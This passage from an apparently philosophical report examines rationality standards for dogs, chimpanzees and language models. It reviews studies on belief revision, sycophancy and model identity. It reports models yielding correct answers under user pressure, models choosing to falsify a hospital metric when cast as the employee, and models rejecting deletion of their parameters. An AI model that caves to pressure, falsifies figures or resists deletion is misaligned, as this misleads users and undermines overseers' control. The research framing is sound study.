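*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested ten models with public weights and 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Suppose A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority. The model answers "B". The researchers then write "Withdraw 'B has priority'" and ask again. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In other cases another candidate had the highest score, so the model should have switched.

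Before the withdrawal, every model answered correctly. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when they should have switched but only 46.7% of the time when they should have kept their answer. The researchers also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems, and let the models write a short explanation before the second answer on some trials. The average accuracy after the withdrawal was:

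| Task | Should keep: direct answer | Should keep: with explanation | Should switch: direct answer | Should switch: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Keeping track of events (bAbI) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic problems (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic problems (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

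The candidate task is the easiest to interpret, because the models often got the logic problems wrong even before anything had changed. Losing priority is no reason to reject B, which can still compete on points. But the models often acted as if B had been eliminated, and some of their explanations compared only the other two candidates. They treated the loss of support for an answer as evidence against it, which is roughly like mistaking an undermining defeater for an overriding one. Telling five of the models to consider the remaining evidence raised their accuracy by only 8.6 percentage points on the candidate cases where they should have kept their answer.

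The experiment is a limited test of how models treat discredited sources, because the researchers withdrew a premise without giving the models any evidence that its source was unreliable. Also, when someone takes back a statement and repeats the question, people could reasonably suspect that the speaker expects a different answer, and they might make the same mistake as the models for that reason.

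### Pressure and evidence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how four small models responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model had answered a question correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked, "Are you sure?" When it had answered incorrectly, the user supplied a reference note that supported the right answer. In a third condition, the user presented the text of the note as a personal opinion, beginning "I think". The results, averaged over four sets of questions, were:

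| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after the note | Corrected it after the same text as an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

The first two columns of results come from different questions, so we can't infer that pressure influenced the Llama models more than evidence did. A user's opinion is some evidence, since users sometimes know the answer, but a model that gives up 70% of its right answers because a user disagrees gives that opinion far too much weight. Qwen was much better at distinguishing pressure from evidence. The note had less effect on all four models when it was presented as an opinion, which is reasonable if reference notes are usually more reliable than users.

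It is difficult to fix one problem without creating the other. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 to resist pressure on fact-checking questions, it yielded 32.9 percentage points less often, but it corrected its mistakes after the note 53.7 points less often. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) likewise found that making models less sycophantic can make them less responsive to context in general. Ma and colleagues also found that many of the same neurons and attention heads contribute to both yielding and updating. This overlap could mean that the models have a general tendency to change their answers that depends only loosely on whether they have been given a good reason, but it isn't enough to show this, because any change of answer probably uses some of the same components.

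There is more direct evidence that some models weigh sources badly. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. On average, the models adopted a wrong answer 57.91% of the time when the prompt stated it without a source, 45.11% when the prompt attributed it to an authority, and 39.78% when the prompt appealed to what other people thought. An expert's opinion should normally count for more than an unsourced claim. The models may have read the unsourced statement as part of the question, but taken "an expert says" as a sign that the claim could be false.

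A stricter test would set weak evidence against strong evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a design in which the prompt contains evidence about a policy such as a universal basic income, while a user who claims to be a student, an economist or a Nobel laureate insists on the opposite view. The design treats a model as correct if it follows the evidence in the prompt. However, a Nobel laureate's opinion about economics is also evidence, possibly better than a short passage in a prompt. To tell whether a model weighs the two properly, researchers would have to specify how reliable each is.

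Models can also fail to change their answers when they should. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) found that models seldom retracted their wrong answers, even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. Their activations suggested that they represented these answers as true when they gave them, which helped explain why they did not retract them. If so, these models were at least sensitive to what they took to be true, and went wrong because they were mistaken about it.

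Most of these results come from models far smaller and weaker than the best models of late 2026. They show how a system can fail to respond to reasons while giving fluent answers, but they are a poor guide to what the best models can do.

### The Acquisition Problem for language models

If a stronger model passed all these tests, we would still have to ask how it learned to pass them. Niederl and Virányi raised this question, the Acquisition Problem, about animals that learn to distrust a source through repeated disappointment. Extending it to language models is this report's argument, not theirs.

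Language models are trained on many stories in which a witness turns out to have been drunk, a study fraudulent, or a thermometer broken, and these stories usually go on to say what people concluded. So when a user tells a model that a witness was drunk and the model becomes less confident in the testimony, it may have assessed the witness's reliability, or it may just be continuing a familiar kind of story.

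The problem is in some ways worse for models than for dogs. A dog that has followed misleading pointing has experienced only the disappointments, whereas a model's training text also includes the correct response, often with an explanation of why it is correct. Researchers can also control what a dog experiences in the laboratory, but few outsiders know exactly what a leading model was trained on.

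However, learning from human examples doesn't show that a model can't respond to reasons. The same argument would rule out children, who also learn from other people which excuses are suspicious and which instruments break. The relevant test is whether what a learner has picked up also works in unfamiliar cases. Park and colleagues found that training models on the candidate task greatly improved their performance on that task but transferred only modestly and unevenly to the other three. At least in these models, training can improve belief revision on one kind of problem without producing a general ability to revise beliefs.

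Failure is easier to interpret than success. If a model drops candidate B for no reason, we can't explain the failure by supposing that it has never read about someone losing one advantage and winning on another.

### A test with new material

A better test would use material the model could not have seen. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) did something similar for logic in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave models arguments about what people must or may do and about what is certain or possible. Some arguments fitted common sense, some contradicted it, and some used made-up words, as in "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet." The models showed human-like biases, including a tendency to judge arguments partly by their content instead of their logic.

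The same approach could work for discredited sources. Suppose a ship is equally likely to be in Oam or Tel, and two invented instruments give independent readings. The vint indicates Oam, a reading that is 4 times as likely if the ship is in Oam as if it is in Tel. The brellin indicates Tel, a reading that is 12 times as likely if the ship is in Tel as if it is in Oam. The odds are now 3 to 1 in favour of Tel, so the probability of Oam is 25%. The model then learns that the brellin's 12-to-1 ratio holds only at low tide, that at high tide the brellin indicates Tel wherever the ship is, and that the tide was high.

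The brellin's reading is no longer evidence either way, which leaves odds of 4 to 1 in favour of Oam, or 80%. A model that ignored the new information would stay at 25% for Oam. One that discarded all its evidence would answer 50%, and one that treated the brellin's failure as evidence against Tel would go above 80%. In a control condition the tide is low, so the answer should remain 25%. The two prompts would differ by only one word, and neither would contain a word such as "unreliable" that might trigger a familiar response.

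Other versions could make familiar responses wrong. For example, one could describe an imaginary country where witnesses remember more accurately when drunk. A model that relied on ordinary stories would wrongly discount the drunk witnesses' testimony. Because later models might be trained on the questions, researchers would also need to keep them private, and they would need to look at the first answers before giving feedback.

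The strictest test would use a model trained on text with no examples of discredited sources, much as the tunnel experiment would keep animals from encountering the crucial combination beforehand. Training such a model would be expensive and perhaps impossible, because these examples are so common in human writing. Even without it, success on the brellin test would be good evidence that a model has a general ability to handle undermining defeaters, which it would probably have learned from people, as people themselves do.

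### Whether any of this requires introspection

Fleig-Goldstein's condition doesn't require introspection, since a system meets it by adjusting its behaviour, and Sekatskaya's weak reasons-responsiveness doesn't mention introspection. Fenoglio treats introspection as irrelevant to standing, because even a model that reported its internal states perfectly would not thereby gain a position in a practice where participants hold one another to account.

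Sarma's alarm is closer to introspection because it detects that something is wrong with the agent's own processing. Sarma says it is accessible only from the first-person point of view, so that no outside observation could establish that a system has it. But Sarma also compares it to a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its software stops responding. A watchdog timer doesn't need to represent the state of the software at all. An alarm of that kind could interrupt an agent without giving it any information about its own mind.

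Rousse requires self-knowledge, because a person who treats her earlier claims as commitments must know what they are. Rousse thinks the person ordinarily gains this knowledge by considering the world, which still counts as introspection under Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition. Dung's sufficient condition also involves introspection, at least if the reasons an agent reflects on are its own beliefs. But Dung does not say the condition is necessary, so an agent might act for reasons without introspecting.

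A model could pass the tests of belief revision by thinking only about candidates or ships. In the candidate task, it can keep B as its answer because B has the most points, even if it doesn't know that it chose B before. When Park and colleagues partly blocked the models' access to their own earlier answers, accuracy on the cases where they should have kept B rose by 0.9 percentage points. Blocking access to the original evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. This suggests that the models needed the list of scores in this task, which was the simplest of the four. The other three tasks showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of blocking.

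## Which standards of rationality apply to which agents

People apply several standards of rationality, and each presupposes certain capacities. For example, a model can have good reason to keep B as its answer without knowing that it chose B before. It does well by one standard, but someone who expects it to remember and defend its choices may say that it falls short. Before asking how well a dog or a language model does by a standard, we need to know whether the standard applies to it.

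### Irrational or outside the rule's scope

As *Rationality and higher-order intentionality* (2001) explains, people contrast "rational" with "non-rational" when they call humans rational animals, and with "irrational" when they criticise someone for, say, having inconsistent beliefs. Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, finds a similar difference in the history of the word. For about two hundred years after its first recorded use in 1398, "rational" meant only having the faculty of reason. Today we also expect people to use that faculty, so someone who could think coherently but doesn't is not fully rational. A stone doesn't have the faculty, so its lack of coherent beliefs is not a failure.

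Broome's *Rationality* defines a fully rational person as one who satisfies all the requirements of rationality that she is under. Many of these requirements are conditional. Suppose that if you believe you ought to go home, rationality requires you to intend to go home. A dog with no beliefs about what it ought to do can't break this rule. The dog satisfies it only trivially, as a childless person satisfies a rule about sending one's children to school, so it is less misleading to say that the rule doesn't apply to the dog.

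When an animal fails a test, it can be hard to tell whether it has violated a standard or the standard doesn't apply to it. The dogs that treated a reliable and an unreliable informant alike may have been unable to judge reliability, or they may have been confused by the task. Success in other settings helps to show which explanation is right, as it does for the human adults who failed a similar task. But if Hurley is right that animals have islands of rationality, a standard may apply to an animal's dealings with dominant rivals and not to its search for fruit.

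Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, suggest that language models often look irrational because we judge them by measures other than the goals of their training. This may explain many of the models' mistakes, but it doesn't exempt them from those measures. Which standards apply to an agent depends on what it can do, regardless of how it gained those abilities. For example, natural selection favoured gazelles that left offspring, but a gazelle can still go wrong by ignoring a lion in plain view.

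### What the standards presuppose

The requirement of consistency applies to any agent whose beliefs can conflict, even if the agent doesn't know it has them. Broome gives the example of believing that it is raining, then looking up from your work and seeing that the rain has stopped. Unconscious processes remove the old belief, much as they do in the gazelle. But he doubts that rationality requires complete consistency. Most people believe that some of their beliefs are false while also believing each of them, and forbidding this would be implausibly demanding.

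To take the means to its ends, an agent needs goals and some grasp of what brings them about. Broome imagines someone who intends to visit Venice and believes she won't get there without buying a ticket, but doesn't intend to buy one. His exact rule applies only if she also believes that she won't buy the ticket unless she intends to. This belief is about her own intention, but it isn't introspective, because it concerns what would happen if she lacked that intention. The rule as he words it therefore doesn't apply to an animal without the concept of intention. But a hungry rat that knows the lever produces food, and has no reason not to press it, seems to make a similar mistake if it just sits there. Hurley argues that even if reasons for belief had to involve concepts, reasons for action might not, so a looser rule can apply to the rat.

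The standard of fitting beliefs to evidence requires an agent's beliefs to change with what it perceives or learns, but doesn't require the agent to think about those beliefs. This standard can conflict with consistency or with practical reasons. Broome imagines a demon that will destroy the world unless you have contradictory beliefs. You would then have excellent reason to have them, but you would not be fully rational if you did.

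Calibration is a standard for degrees of confidence. If someone is calibrated, about 80% of the things she is 80% sure of are true. An agent can have degrees of confidence without representing them, so calibration need not involve introspection. Acting on one's doubts may involve it, since Proust and Carruthers disagree about whether a monkey that declines a test is monitoring its memory. An agent can also distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones without being calibrated. A student who is 99% sure of her right answers and 95% sure of her wrong ones can tell them apart, but she is far too confident in the wrong ones. Most of the experiments on animals and models test whether they can tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether they are calibrated.

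To respond to higher-order evidence, an agent must let one piece of information change how much weight it gives another. A chimpanzee can do this while thinking only about a stone and a rattle, but the woman who learned about the pill in her coffee has to think about her own eyesight, so she needs something closer to introspection.

Answering for one's reasons requires much more. The agent must be able to communicate its grounds, remember what it has claimed, and know what it believes and why. This involves introspection in Kammerer and Frankish's liberal sense, but it doesn't obviously require privileged access, let alone a special inner sense.

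*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) treats rationality in general as meeting a community's standards of justification. This explains well why some academic disciplines prefer logical arguments and others prefer narratives, but it works less well for the simpler standards. No community has standards of justification for gazelles, but a gazelle that ignores a lion has still made a mistake from its own point of view, since it wants to live and can see the danger.

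### The enkratic requirement

The enkratic requirement is, roughly, that you intend to do what you believe you ought to do. People who violate it are akratic, or weak-willed. In Broome's version, the requirement applies if you believe that you yourself ought to do something and that whether you do it depends on whether you intend to. An agent therefore needs beliefs about what it ought to do, but it doesn't need to know that it has them. For example, you might notice the time, realise you ought to go home soon, and form the intention to go without thinking about your own mind.

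*The Enkratic Requirement* points out that someone can meet the requirement in the wrong way. Suppose Ana judges that she ought to visit her aunt because her aunt is lonely, but intends to go only because her aunt has a new television. Her intention matches her judgement by luck. The paper proposes that the requirement demands treating considerations consistently as reasons, so Ana would have to give her aunt's loneliness some weight both when she judges what she ought to do and when she decides what to do.

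Language models produce sentences about what people ought to do. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 248 scenarios to test whether the models act accordingly. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients wait 38 minutes on average. If the figure is below 30, the hospital will get a bonus that would pay for three jobs, including Dana's. In one conversation, the model reads about Dana and says which option is right. In a separate conversation, the model is told that it is Dana and must choose an option by giving a single letter. OLMo 3 7B consistently judged that Dana should record the true figure, but when told it was Dana, it chose to enter 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

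This model took the action it had judged wrong in about one in five of the screened scenarios, more often than it did without the pressure. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar gap. The test detected no gap in Tulu 3, which another developer made from the same Llama weights, so the gap seems to depend on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Reasoning about the stakes before acting reduced the gap in both models that had it.

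These models may not have violated the enkratic requirement. They judged that Dana shouldn't falsify the figure, not that they themselves shouldn't. They also reasoned before judging but not before acting, which may partly explain the gap between their judgements and their actions. And the judgements and actions took place in different conversations, so if each conversation is a separate agent, no agent acted against its own judgement.

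A parallel requirement for beliefs forbids believing something while judging that your evidence doesn't justify it. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, notes that this requirement doesn't settle whether to give up the belief or the judgment. Developers might still build an AI agent to drop every conclusion it judges unjustified, but Agolli gives an example in which this would make the agent worse.

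Suppose a reliable evaluator has warned the agent about 1,000 of its conclusions, of which 100 rest on sound reasoning and 900 do not. The agent gains a point for each sound conclusion it keeps and loses a point for each unsound one. It scores 0 if it drops them all and −800 if it keeps them all. Now suppose an internal signal is present in 95 of the sound cases and only 45 of the unsound ones. If the agent keeps only the conclusions with the signal, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

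Suppose instead that the agent's self-assessment can't use this signal and relies on a different check. Of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, the self-assessment rejects 101, of which 57 are sound and 44 unsound. Dropping those 101 would lower the agent's score to 50 − 57 + 44 = 37. The self-assessment is right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions, but wrong about most of those on which it would overrule the agent. It is still useful because only 1 of the 39 conclusions it approves is unsound, so the agent knows to check the other 101 before reporting them.

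The example shows that an agent can make its beliefs less accurate by resolving a conflict in its mind. It doesn't show that the conflict is fully rational, and it would be better still if the self-assessment could use the signal. Agolli acknowledges that no study has found a current system with this structure. The requirement applies only to agents that assess whether their own beliefs are justified, which involves introspection at least in the liberal sense.

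### A dog, a chimpanzee and a language model

The table summarises which standards apply to each agent and, where there is evidence, how well the agent does. The last column assumes that language models have beliefs, or states enough like beliefs for the standards to make sense.

| Standard | Does it require introspection? | Dog | Chimpanzee | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent beliefs | No | Applies | Applies | Applies, but it is disputed to what |
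| Taking means to one's ends | No | Applies | Applies | Applies when it pursues a goal |
| Fitting belief to evidence | No | Applies | Applies; does well in tests | Applies; results uneven |
| Calibrated confidence | No, though acting on doubts might | Unclear | Applies; sensitive to uncertainty | Applies; somewhat sensitive to uncertainty |
| Responding to higher-order evidence | Only if the evidence is about one's own mind | Unclear | Probably applies to evidence about the world | Applies; results uneven |
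| Doing what one judges one ought to do | No, but it requires judgements about what one ought to do | Probably outside its scope | Probably outside its scope | Applies if it makes such judgements |
| Answering for one's reasons | Yes, in the liberal sense | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Disputed |

The dog's entries are marked "unclear" because the evidence is weak. Association could explain the dogs' distrust of a misleading person, and their failure with the two informants may only show that the task was confusing. These results don't establish that dogs are irrational or that the standard doesn't apply to them.

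The stone experiment makes it likely that chimpanzees can respond to some higher-order evidence, though it is less clear whether they can doubt their own eyesight. The apes that didn't check again when a partner's choice conflicted with their own belief may have had a lapse or reached the limit of what they can take into account.

The entry about what chimpanzees judge they ought to do is also uncertain. A chimpanzee that distracts itself with toys while food piles up may be resisting temptation, but it could be balancing two desires without judging that it ought to wait. Borchert and Dewey, in *In Praise of Animals*, think one could argue that a few kinds of animals, perhaps including apes, have moral concepts, but their own argument doesn't depend on this.

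The standards for evidence apply to the small models that dropped candidate B without reason or gave up right answers under pressure. These models often updated correctly in other cases, so these look like real failures, though stronger models may not share them. The entry on confidence is based on the experiments in which models could abstain.

People disagree about whether a model can answer for its reasons, partly because models have a mixed record of reporting why they made a choice, and partly because Fenoglio, for one, thinks even perfect reports would not be enough.

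### Which thing is the agent?

Suppose a model tells one user that a bridge is safe and tells another, who has given it the same information, that it isn't. If one agent gave both answers, it seems to have contradicted itself, whereas two agents would only be disagreeing, as two engineers might.

Some differences between a model's answers are noise. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) treats a belief as a hidden state that any single answer may reflect imperfectly. It finds that attributing beliefs in this way helps predict what highly capable models do, at least in the decision problems it studies. If a model says that a bridge is safe in 19 conversations out of 20, the exception is weak evidence that it has contradictory beliefs. Systematic differences are harder to dismiss as noise, for instance if the answer depends on whether the user sounds worried.

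Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review several candidates for what the mind might be:

- the model, meaning the trained network in general
- a physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running the model
- a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, on whatever hardware
- a thread, which is a whole conversation even if different models take turns in it.

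Hardware is an unpromising candidate for the agent, because one conversation may move between servers and one server may handle many conversations at once. David Chalmers rejects the trained network partly because its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits it. He favours the thread, while Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate.

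Appealing to coherence here risks circularity. If we count something as a single agent only when its beliefs are consistent, we can turn any contradiction into a disagreement by counting two agents instead of one. But a person who praises a plan at work and condemns it at home is still one inconsistent person. As Beckmann and Butlin report, Goldstein and Lederman guard against this problem by adding that we shouldn't divide a system too finely.

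A better approach is to ask where a system could notice and resolve a conflict. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a model carries a great deal of information from one part of a conversation to the next, in its internal processing as well as in the visible text. At the 101st token, Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to its processing of earlier tokens (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, each connecting to 100 earlier positions). Jonathan Birch thinks the connections between steps are too limited for any mind to persist through a conversation. Even if he is right, the system can use what it said earlier to correct what it says next. Separate conversations ordinarily have no such connection. It is therefore reasonable to expect consistency within a conversation, and to treat systematic differences between conversations as a fault in the network that developers can correct through training.

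This doesn't settle the matter, because a model can present different characters. An assistant that plays a flat-earther in a story doesn't contradict itself when it later says the earth is round. Beckmann and Butlin therefore suggest that the mind might be a persona, either within one conversation or wherever the same model adopts it. If the persona is one mind across conversations, the assistant that called the bridge safe and the assistant that called it unsafe could still be a single inconsistent agent.

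Personas can also change without anyone intending it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agents that lost the standing instruction assigning them a persona but kept their conversation record. Some continued chatting normally while identifying themselves as the underlying software. After the conversation had recovered, only 1 of 18 still spoke as the persona, compared with 17 of 17 that had kept the instruction. If such an agent had made a promise as the persona, it is unclear whether the later speaker would have to keep it.

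Asking the model what it is may not help. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six coherent ways to think of an AI self, including the weights, a single instance, a character and the whole system with its tools. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), models answered questions about themselves differently depending on their self-conception. When they thought of themselves as an agent with tools, they rejected the deletion of their parameters in 19% to 70% of responses. Four of the five models did so less often than when they identified with their weights.

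Perhaps no single candidate is right for every standard. Calibration depends on how often judgements turn out to be true over many cases, so it makes more sense to assess the network, or a persona across conversations, than a conversation that contains one prediction. The enkratic requirement applies only when a judgement and an intention belong to the same agent. In Reblitz-Richardson's experiment, the two came from separate conversations, so they conflicted only if the agent is the network or a persona that spans both.

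Agolli agrees that two answers to two prompts aren't enough for akrasia. The agent would have to use its belief as a premise in further reasoning, while its adverse judgement affected what it reported or checked. Agolli also suggests changing the internal signal to see whether only the belief changes, and changing the evaluator's record to see whether only the judgement changes. If so, that would be good evidence of two separate states, but weaker evidence that they belong to one agent, since two agents working together could produce the same pattern.

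### Praise and accountability

Whether an animal responds to reasons may affect whether it deserves credit for what it does. Borchert and Dewey describe Scarlett, a cat who went into a burning building to save her five kittens and was so badly burned that she couldn't open her eyes. They think she is praiseworthy, as a human mother would be. On their account, an agent is praiseworthy for a right action if the reasons that explain why she did it are also the reasons that make it right. The danger to the kittens explains both why Scarlett went in and why it was right to save them, so she didn't need to think of it as right to deserve praise.

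Their main support is the example of Huckleberry Finn, which they take from Nomy Arpaly. Huck believes he ought to hand over Jim, who has escaped from slavery, and thinks himself weak when he doesn't. But Huck is moved by Jim's humanity and their friendship, and he seems to deserve praise. Broome says of the same case that Huck violates the enkratic requirement but might be more rational overall for not intending to hand Jim over. If so, someone can violate this requirement while responding well to reasons.

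Arpaly doesn't extend her account to dogs, because she thinks moral standards don't apply to them. In her view, calling a dog vicious for ignoring moral reasons would be like calling it a philistine for failing to appreciate Mahler. Borchert and Dewey reply that even if dogs can't grasp respect for persons, they can respond to another creature's pain, which is also a moral reason. Humans respond to many more moral reasons, so they can be praiseworthy for many more things. This reply is strong for anyone who already thinks that Huck deserves praise, but it won't persuade those who think he would have to see his action as right to deserve it.

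It is harder to establish what moved Scarlett. Borchert and Dewey recommend choosing the explanation that makes an animal's behaviour most rational while fitting the evidence, and attributing its failures to cognitive limits where possible. A cat can't grasp what medical help is, so she isn't ignoring a reason when she doesn't seek it for a sick kitten. They are right that any behaviour, including human behaviour, has infinitely many possible explanations, so observation alone can't choose between them. But it doesn't follow that we should accept the most generous one. On Fitzpatrick's principle, we should leave the question open until the evidence favours one explanation.

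Borchert and Dewey distinguish whether an action reflects well or badly on an agent from whether others should hold the agent accountable for it. Even if Scarlett is praiseworthy, for example, it may be pointless to praise her. They also think blame is more complicated than praise. It isn't clear that a wolf does anything wrong by killing a fawn, because the wolf would otherwise starve.

Rousse ties accountability to reflective self-consciousness, the ability to make up one's own mind and answer for the result. This plausibly explains why it was absurd for courts to put animals on trial, as they once did. A defendant who can't understand the charge can't answer it or resolve to do better. Rousse's view is compatible with thinking that Scarlett's rescue reflects well on her, unless praiseworthiness also requires reflection, as Korsgaard's account implies. Borchert and Dewey note that Korsgaard's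 account excludes many humans as well as other animals.

*In praise of animals* denies in a footnote that a robot that rescues kittens would respond to reasons, because it does nothing unless a human steers or programs it. Without this denial, the paper's account might seem to make machines praiseworthy too. The argument is convincing for a robot under remote control, whose operator has the reasons, but less so for a system that learns from training and then acts without anyone choosing its individual moves. If such a system were really moved by the danger to the kittens, it is hard to see why its origins should matter. But being moved in this way requires more than producing the right behaviour, and the evidence doesn't settle whether current models meet that condition.

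Accountability is a further problem for language models, because it usually presupposes someone who persists over time. Rousse points out that developers retrain models, restore earlier versions and run many copies at once. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice and its developer replaces it with last month's version. That version never gave the advice, so it has nothing to retract, and demanding an explanation from it would be like asking someone to apologise for a colleague. The developer can still answer for having released the model that gave the advice.
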